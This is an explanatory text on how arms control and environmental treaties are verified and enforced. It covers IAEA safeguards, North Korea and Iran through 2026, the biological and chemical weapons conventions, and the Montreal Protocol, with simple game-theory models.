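The treaty gave inspectors regular access to reactors and fuel plants in countries whose neighbours had reason to worry, and it made a secret weapons programme a breach that others could act on. Alliances and threats could not do this. Nobody can say how many countries this kept from building nuclear weapons, because those under the most American pressure were usually also members, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

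### How inspectors keep count

The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. A weapon needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, therefore track this material. Each state declares all the uranium and plutonium it holds and where it keeps them, and inspectors compare the state's records with their own measurements.

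The accounting resembles a shop's stocktake:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should end the year with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, either the instruments are slightly off or somebody has taken a kilogram.

The IAEA judges how much a discrepancy matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics think a skilled designer would need much less than the IAEA assumes.

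Accounting alone works well for a research reactor but badly for a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, a loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go unnoticed. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras to record what happens between visits. As long as the seals are intact and the footage is complete, inspectors do not have to measure everything again. If a seal is broken or footage is missing, they may never be able to reconstruct what they missed.

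### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

IAEA inspections under the treaty checked what a state had declared. Iraq was an NPT member with a clean inspection record when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors with much wider powers then discovered that it had been secretly enriching uranium for a weapon, and had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, a research complex the IAEA inspected regularly. In those earlier inspections, the IAEA had visited only the buildings Iraq had declared.

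The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report uranium mines, nuclear research, the manufacture of centrifuges (fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) and the purpose of every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces to collect particles that reveal past work with uranium or plutonium.

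Another change requires states to send the IAEA the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as they decide to build it. Previously, they could wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

However, the Additional Protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it or stop applying it. It also worsens the trade-off between transparency and security because it opens more sites to inspectors.

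### North Korea joined, cheated and left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but samples from its Yongbyon complex suggested several. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

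Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. It carried out five more tests by the end of 2017.

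The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months of arriving, fourteen years before North Korea's first test. In the terms of the detection-lag model, an effective response never came. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) argue in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* that North Korea's leaders thought their regime was at stake and compromised only when they faced military threats, while the United States turned from threats to inducements after 1994. Force would also have been extremely dangerous, since North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

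Koch and colleagues conclude from this and three other cases that a determined violator is very hard to deter. They acknowledge that they chose all four cases because a state had cheated, so the sample leaves out governments that considered cheating and decided against it. Although the Agreed Framework collapsed, it also kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years.

### Iran and the limits of 2015

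Iran, an NPT member, says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran also built an enrichment plant at Natanz that the outside world learned of only in 2002.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is 0.7 percent in natural uranium, 3 to 5 percent in most reactor fuel and about 90 percent in weapons. A country with 60 percent uranium has already done nearly all the work of reaching 90 percent, because most of the other uranium atoms have already been removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 of these for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent there are 26, and at 60 percent there is fewer than one.

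In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The table compares two of these limits with the estimates in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

| | Limit in the 2015 deal | Iran on 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
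| Total enriched uranium | about 203 kg (300 kg as uranium hexafluoride gas) | 9,875 kg |
| Uranium enriched to between 20% and 60% | none | 441 kg |

Both limits were to last 15 years. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and, for ten years, to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, all of an old design. American officials estimated that these steps lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

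The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Donald Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He and other critics objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The expiry dates were a weakness, since the cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, but the American exit removed every limit sooner. It also broke the domestic consensus that Bell and colleagues consider a source of American credibility.

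Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency then lost track of Iran's centrifuge production, and IAEA (2025) says its knowledge of that production "will not be possible to restore".

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites there on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but its uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's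 oil passes.

A memorandum ended that war in June 2026. According to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), it called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and it waived sanctions without permanently lifting them. The two governments have not turned the memorandum into a nuclear agreement. In November, Trump said the United States did not need a deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). Iran's security chief says the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

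The 441 kg contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but by November 2026 inspectors had not verified it for 17 months, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors have returned to the Bushehr power plant but to none of the bombed sites. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attack and do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored much of the uranium.

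Trump has defended the bombing as "the only answer" in the long term. It made it harder for Iran to build a bomb quickly, because Iran lost most of its known centrifuges, but it also made any attempt harder to detect. Nobody outside Iran can now say which effect is larger.

The trade-off between transparency and security is unusually severe for Iran, because an inspector's report on where its uranium is would also help Israel and the United States bomb it. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Both sides may be right, since a government hiding a weapons programme and one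 that fears another attack would each keep inspectors out.

In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster. They can point out that Iran was bombed while it was in the treaty, whereas North Korea left, built weapons and has not been bombed. But leaving would remove the last legal basis for inspections and might provoke another attack before Iran had a weapon.

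### Why almost every country joined

In the climate model with ten countries, each was better off outside the treaty once enough others had joined. Most countries face a different choice over nuclear weapons. A bomb is expensive, and a country that builds one may lead its neighbours to do the same, which would leave it less safe. Many governments are content to go without as long as their neighbours do too.

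A few governments want a bomb anyway, and if they get one, their neighbours may decide they want one too. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union made the treaty work by jointly coercing such governments. Other scholars had described the treaty as either a grand bargain that most states accept willingly or a cartel that the strong impose on the weak, but Coe and Vaynman think the bargain and the cartel depend on each other.

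Suppose a region has ten states, and a bomb costs each of them 3. For eight of them, a bomb is worth 1 if no neighbour has one and 4 if any neighbour does. The other two value a bomb at 5 regardless. Without a penalty, those two build bombs and the other eight then do the same. If a penalty of slightly more than 2 deters the two, the eight abstain without being penalised.

Suppose that two superpowers each value a region without bombs at 1.5, and that deterring one state costs 1. Neither superpower would pay 2 to deter both states alone, but each would pay 1 if they split the cost. If all ten states wanted bombs regardless, each superpower's share would be 5, and neither would pay. The superpowers are therefore willing to pay for coercion only because most states don't need to be coerced, and those states hold back only because they expect the superpowers to stop the rest.

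Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the superpowers' experience with France and China, which became more difficult allies once they had nuclear weapons. They support this with records of how the treaty was negotiated and enforced, and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty and its enforcement greatly reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

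In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this account of why the superpowers began to cooperate. He argues that they did so because the Soviet Union could now strike the United States, which gave both a reason to stabilise the Cold War, and because Moscow worried above all about a nuclear-armed West Germany. His objection is more about why the superpowers colluded than about whether their collusion worked.

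In the same forum, Julia Macdonald raises the harder question of what happens without two superpowers willing to share the work. China has been North Korea's main trading partner but has never applied enough pressure to make it disarm. The great powers did act together on Iran in 2015. But when Britain, France and Germany moved to restore UN sanctions in September 2025, Russia and China rejected the step as invalid. The United States and Israel then bombed Iran to enforce the rules as they saw them. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power rivalry is eroding the whole system. So far, though, no country has followed North Korea out of the treaty.

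### The disarmament promise

Non-nuclear members complain that they have kept their side of the bargain while the five recognised nuclear states have not. The NPT was originally meant to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely after the nuclear states promised further steps towards disarmament, including a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. That treaty was finished in 1996 but has never taken effect, because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. In 2017 frustrated governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

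The nuclear states can answer that they have cut their arsenals deeply since the 1980s and that Article VI sets no deadline. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in 2025.

The members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because he saw no consensus.

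The draft had already lost most of what the non-nuclear states wanted. Early versions criticised the expansion of arsenals and called for a successor to New START and a halt to the production of material for bombs. None of this remained by the fourth revision. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments, even though they had spent the conference accusing one another. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the failure on both their resistance and the Iran war.

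Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a mass exit from the treaty is still unlikely, because most members forgo nuclear weapons for their own security. Their resentment is more likely to weaken inspections and enforcement. Brazil, one of six countries that jointly criticised the nuclear states after the conference, has never accepted the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 defence strategy, it ruled out further non-proliferation commitments until the nuclear states made progress on disarming.

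## The ban on biological weapons, which has no inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It took effect in 1975 and binds 189 countries, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). The convention lets no country keep the weapons it covers and has no inspectors, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and sends inspectors to the rest.

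Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins (poisons that living things make) of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up equipment for delivering them as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war.

The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine but not to attack anyone. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspected country may hold a veto.

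### Why the United States gave them up first

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. In public he warned of their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His government also had more practical reasons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

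American trials in the 1960s suggested that biological weapons could work over large areas. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that this was a reason to abandon them, because the United States had no interest in pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy.

Britain proposed in 1968 to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union insisted on banning both together until 1971. The negotiators left out inspections partly because Moscow refused to admit foreign inspectors, and partly because American and British officials doubted that inspections could work. Those officials accepted the risk of cheating because they expected a country that cheated to gain little. Washington also had little left to bargain with, since Nixon had already renounced biological weapons without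 waiting for a treaty.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made real medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at dozens of sites in the late 1980s. Other estimates differ, but it was by far the largest biological weapons programme in history.

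The civilian cover worked well because satellite images could show the buildings but not what the people inside intended. The military laboratories were closed to outsiders, and few Soviet officials knew the full extent of the work.

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and asked for an explanation, but they could not send anyone to investigate. Outside experts disagreed about the cause, and in the 1980s Meselson found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992 he took a team to Sverdlovsk to map the victims' movements, and they found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

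Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American leaders then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He ordered it to end. Britain, Russia and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years amid disputes over access. Several Russian military laboratories have never let in foreign inspectors.

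Other governments therefore took about fourteen years from 1975 to get solid evidence of the violation. If each period in the detection-lag model is one year, that is longer than any lag at which restraint held in the model's worked examples.

### Why checking is hard

Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and easy to measure. Counting a stock of germs proves little because germs multiply, and a biological weapons programme can fit into a small building. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that a state can use the same equipment and processes to make a medicine or a weapon. For this reason, some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible.

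False alarms would be as much of a problem as missed violations. Suppose 10,000 sites around the world have suitable equipment and 10 of them hide weapons work. Inspectors visit every site and correctly suspect 9 of the 10, but they also wrongly suspect 5 percent of the innocent sites, or about 500. Less than 2 percent of the suspected sites would then be hiding weapons work. An inspector counting warheads on a missile seldom faces this problem, because a warhead above the declared number is a violation whatever its owner intended.

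Inspectors would also see valuable secrets. Drug companies fear losing commercial secrets, such as the strains and production methods behind a new medicine. Inspections of military laboratories that develop vaccines and detectors may show an enemy which diseases a country cannot yet defend against. The transparency-security trade-off is especially bad here because a visit could expose many secrets while proving little about compliance.

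### The protocol that failed in 2001

After the Soviet admission, the convention's members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol. The draft would have required each state to declare its most relevant sites, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories. A new organisation would have made routine visits to some of them and investigated suspected violations.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes to the text could make it acceptable. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Supporters, including European governments, wanted the visits to make cheating more complicated, because a secret programme would have to keep its story consistent across declarations, staff and records. They had never expected the visits to catch every cheat.

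Both sides had valid arguments, but the American objection about secrets was partly self-interested. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, and had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb in one of them. American officials considered the work legal because its purpose was defensive, which a foreign inspector might have found hard to judge.

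Some members still send each other voluntary annual reports, but many do not. In 2022 members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, and its seven subjects include compliance and verification. The group failed to finish its work in 2025, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting that December. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. States had made progress on a body to review new science, but still disagreed over controls on sending biological materials and technology abroad. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

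In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also welcomed it.

No plan followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that his government published no document explaining it. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025, American officials suggested using AI to help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state, mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

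Fluegel thinks diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening, since the United States had resisted verification for decades. That may be right, but AI would not remove the main difficulty, which is that peaceful and hostile work look much the same. Software could search far more records than a team of inspectors could, but it would still have to infer what the work was for.

### Chemical weapons have inspectors

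The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans weapons that are also closely related to many civilian products, yet its members accept inspections. Chemical arsenals are easier to check than biological ones because armies need large stocks, which require factories and storage depots. The chemical industry also helped to design the inspections, and those being inspected can protect some secrets.

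The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. States declare their weapons and the relevant factories, and inspectors check the declarations on site. By August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), inspectors had made 3,518 weapons-related visits and 4,891 visits to industrial sites. States had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of weapons they had declared. The United States was the last of them to finish, in July 2023. Only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

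Routine inspections cover the sites that states declare. To look for hidden sites, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection powers in arms control, but no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

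A government that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal what its spies know, would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) notes that members have instead asked for improvised missions in countries including Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Syria. The power to demand a challenge inspection can still deter cheating while it goes unused, but it deters less as governments repeatedly pass up chances to use it.

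### What inspectors found and missed in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month, under American and Russian pressure and to avoid airstrikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*). It declared weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). International teams removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war, and in January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that Syria's entire declared stockpile had been destroyed.

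Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons program. Its forces used sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and a chlorine attack hit Douma in 2018. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that destroying weapons stocks could never have made it unavailable.

The United States answered both attacks with airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in 2018 instead. A request would have had a firmer legal basis and might have produced evidence, although Assad's officials had already been misleading inspectors for years. Russia, Assad's ally, had vetoed the renewal of a UN and OPCW investigation in 2017. In 2021, the convention's members imposed a mild penalty on Syria for gassing civilians by suspending its voting rights.

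More evidence emerged after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria's new government has helped the OPCW make 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The rockets were the type used at Ghouta, and Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some bombs matched those used in 2017. Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame without an adequate investigation.

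The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israeli airstrikes had complicated the search for weapons (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

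The OPCW says Assad's government tried "continually, but unsuccessfully" to mislead it. Inspectors doubted the government's declaration from early on, but the deception still hid weapons for more than a decade. The inspections nevertheless removed more than a thousand tonnes of chemicals from a government willing to use them. The Biological Weapons Convention had no way to do the same in the Soviet Union, or even to formally record that a declaration contained discrepancies.

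### Is an unverified ban worth having?

The Soviet programme is the best evidence that states cannot rely on a ban without verification. The convention did not stop the programme, and may have made it more attractive by disarming Moscow's rivals. South Africa also ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member, and Iraq ran one after signing but before ratifying. In 2024 the U.S. State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea still had offensive programmes.

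The ban still had some value. It forced the Soviet Union to hide its weapons, and hidden weapons are of little use for deterring or threatening anyone. It also gave Britain and the United States legal grounds to complain once they had Pasechnik's evidence. Koch and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of arms control, accept that the convention may be valuable for setting international norms, even though states cannot verify it and some will inevitably violate it.

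The other explanation is that most states complied because they had little use for the weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons before there was a treaty, and most members had never had a programme to abandon. The governments that banned biological weapons without inspections in 1972 took another two decades to agree on a chemical ban, and then insisted on inspectors. In the terms Downs and colleagues use, the biological ban was shallow for most of its members, so their good record is little evidence of its strength.

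Governments can disagree about how useful biological weapons are, though. Soviet leaders already had thousands of nuclear warheads and still paid for an enormous biological programme. Nobody can be sure that most states complied, either, because the treaty has no inspections. The known violators were discovered largely through defectors, wars and changes of government, so a programme in a country that had none of these could still be secret.

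On balance, the low value of the weapons explains more of the record than the treaty does. This makes the ban fragile, because technology can make the weapons more valuable. On 7 December 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the working group that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons, and that the weapons' destructive potential was greater than ever, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). If he is right, states will need more restraint to keep the ban than they did in 1972, and they still cannot check whether others are complying.

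## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, ended the production of chemicals that people everywhere relied on in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, whereas most members of the biological weapons ban had nothing to give up. Every country has joined, and they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Yet each country's emissions thin the ozone layer above all the others, so governments should have been tempted to free-ride, as in the climate model with ten countries.

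Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The main chemicals that destroyed it were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn, poison people or break down easily. Because they last for decades, they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom is unchanged after destroying an ozone molecule, so it can destroy thousands more. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed this mechanism in 1974. Halons, a group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, release bromine, which has a similar effect. The loss is worst over Antarctica, where British scientists reported an "ozone hole" in 1985. According to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, a ring of wind there traps very cold air, and clouds form in it whose particles promote the reactions.

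### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

During the negotiations the United States proposed a 95 percent cut and the European Community suggested a freeze. They compromised on a 50 percent cut, as Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008). Britain had resisted deep cuts partly to protect Imperial Chemical Industries, a large producer.

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and 50 percent from 1998. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials could watch a few factories and ports instead of millions of refrigerators. A few reluctant governments could not stop the 50 percent cut, because it would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing two-thirds of consumption,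 decided otherwise.

Negotiators had evidence that a 50 percent cut in CFCs would keep ozone loss small. The cut soon looked far too weak, because scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

Members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification, according to a United Nations handbook. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments could therefore start with a limit they found tolerable and tighten it as the science and the substitutes improved.

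### Bringing in the reluctant

The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the gases, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without risking having to make cuts before its main competitors did. Enough countries ratified in time for the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989.

Poorer countries used few CFCs, but their use was growing, and production could have moved to them from countries with limits. The treaty let countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person increase their consumption for ten years before they had to cut it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* notes that this was not enough for India, which planned to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first resisted joining.

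In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with up to $240 million for three years, of which $80 million depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. With the fund, a government could join at little cost even if it cared more about affordable refrigerators than about skin cancer decades later.

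The treaty also pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those that didn't. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and buying refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from them. Members could exempt a non-member that showed it was meeting the treaty's limits.

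### How a trade ban changes the choice

Barrett (2016) argues that the international system is very bad at enforcement but very good at coordination. In a coordination problem, each country wants to do what the others do, much as drivers want to use the same side of the road. He thinks the trade ban turned ozone protection into a coordination problem.

The ten countries from the climate model show how. Each can abate at a cost of 4.5, and its abatement gives every country a benefit of 1. Now suppose that members abate and refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each country loses 1 for every country it can no longer trade with. The table shows what one country gets, depending on how many of the others have joined.

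| Others already in | Joining, no trade ban | Staying out, no trade ban | Joining, with trade ban | Staying out, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 0 | −12.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 0 |

Without a ban on trade with non-members, a country is always better off by 3.5 if it stays out of the treaty. With the ban, a country is better off joining once seven others have joined. Either none of the ten countries joins or all of them do, and all are better off if all join. The ban therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and an entry threshold removes the need for trust. If the treaty and its ban take effect only after eight countries have ratified, no country can be bound by a treaty with too few members.

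The real ban covered a much narrower range of goods than the one in this example. It could still work because CFCs were cheap to replace, so even a modest penalty could outweigh what a country saved by staying out of the treaty.

Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat to ban trade with non-members, even though they lose trade too. With CFCs, this was in their own interest, because if they had gone on trading freely, production could have moved to non-members and undone the cuts that members were paying for. Once every country has joined, the ban no longer blocks any trade, so members lose nothing by keeping it.

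South Korea, a big exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992, partly because it feared losing markets. The fund, the ban and the first substitutes came within a few years of one another, so it is hard to say how many countries joined because of each.

### Acting alone would have paid the United States

Some countries did not need a trade ban to make them cut ozone-depleting gases. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion, in 1985 dollars, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States alone made the cuts, it would still receive benefits of $1,373 billion at the same cost. Sunstein, who reports these estimates, concludes that acting alone would have been well justified.

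Most of the benefit came from lives saved far in the future. The EPA expected the extra skin cancers to kill more than five million Americans by 2165 without controls, and 200,000 with a 50 percent cut. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But the benefits of the United States acting alone would have exceeded the cost even if the EPA had overstated them fiftyfold.

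In the ten-country model, a country never gains by cutting emissions alone, but by the EPA's figures the United States would have gained 65 times what it paid by acting alone. Some of its cuts would therefore probably have happened without a treaty. American consumers had more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays in the 1970s, and the government banned CFCs from most sprays in 1978. The treaty was deeper, in Downs and colleagues' sense, for the Europeans, who had wanted only a freeze, and for India.

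The lawyer Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and suggests that governments also act for other reasons. Europe's resistance supports him to some extent. The British and French governments urged caution even though ultraviolet light causes cancer in their countries too. The distribution of the cost seems to have mattered as well as its size.

### DuPont and the substitutes

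About 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter. It had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. In March 1988 its chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after an international panel had reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

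People who draw lessons from the treaty disagree about whether substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty led to the substitutes. Sunstein writes that American industry began to shift in 1986, apparently because it had made significant progress on safe substitutes. Inside Climate News stresses that the treaty assured chemical companies of a growing market for replacements, which encouraged them to innovate.

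The dates fit parts of both accounts. DuPont knew of promising substitutes by 1986, so it could accept a limit without expecting to lose the whole business. But companies didn't make the most important substitute, HFC-134a, on a commercial scale until about 1990, after the treaty had guaranteed demand for it. Because the substitutes cost more than CFCs, few customers would have switched without a limit. A limit that bound foreign rivals also suited DuPont better than a purely American one, which would have left them free to keep selling cheap CFCs abroad.

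### Catching secret production from the air

The treaty has no inspectors who can search a country for hidden factories. Members report their own production and trade, and a committee follows up when the figures show a breach. Scientists can check the total, however, because nature makes no CFCs, and because they know how quickly sunlight destroys them:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

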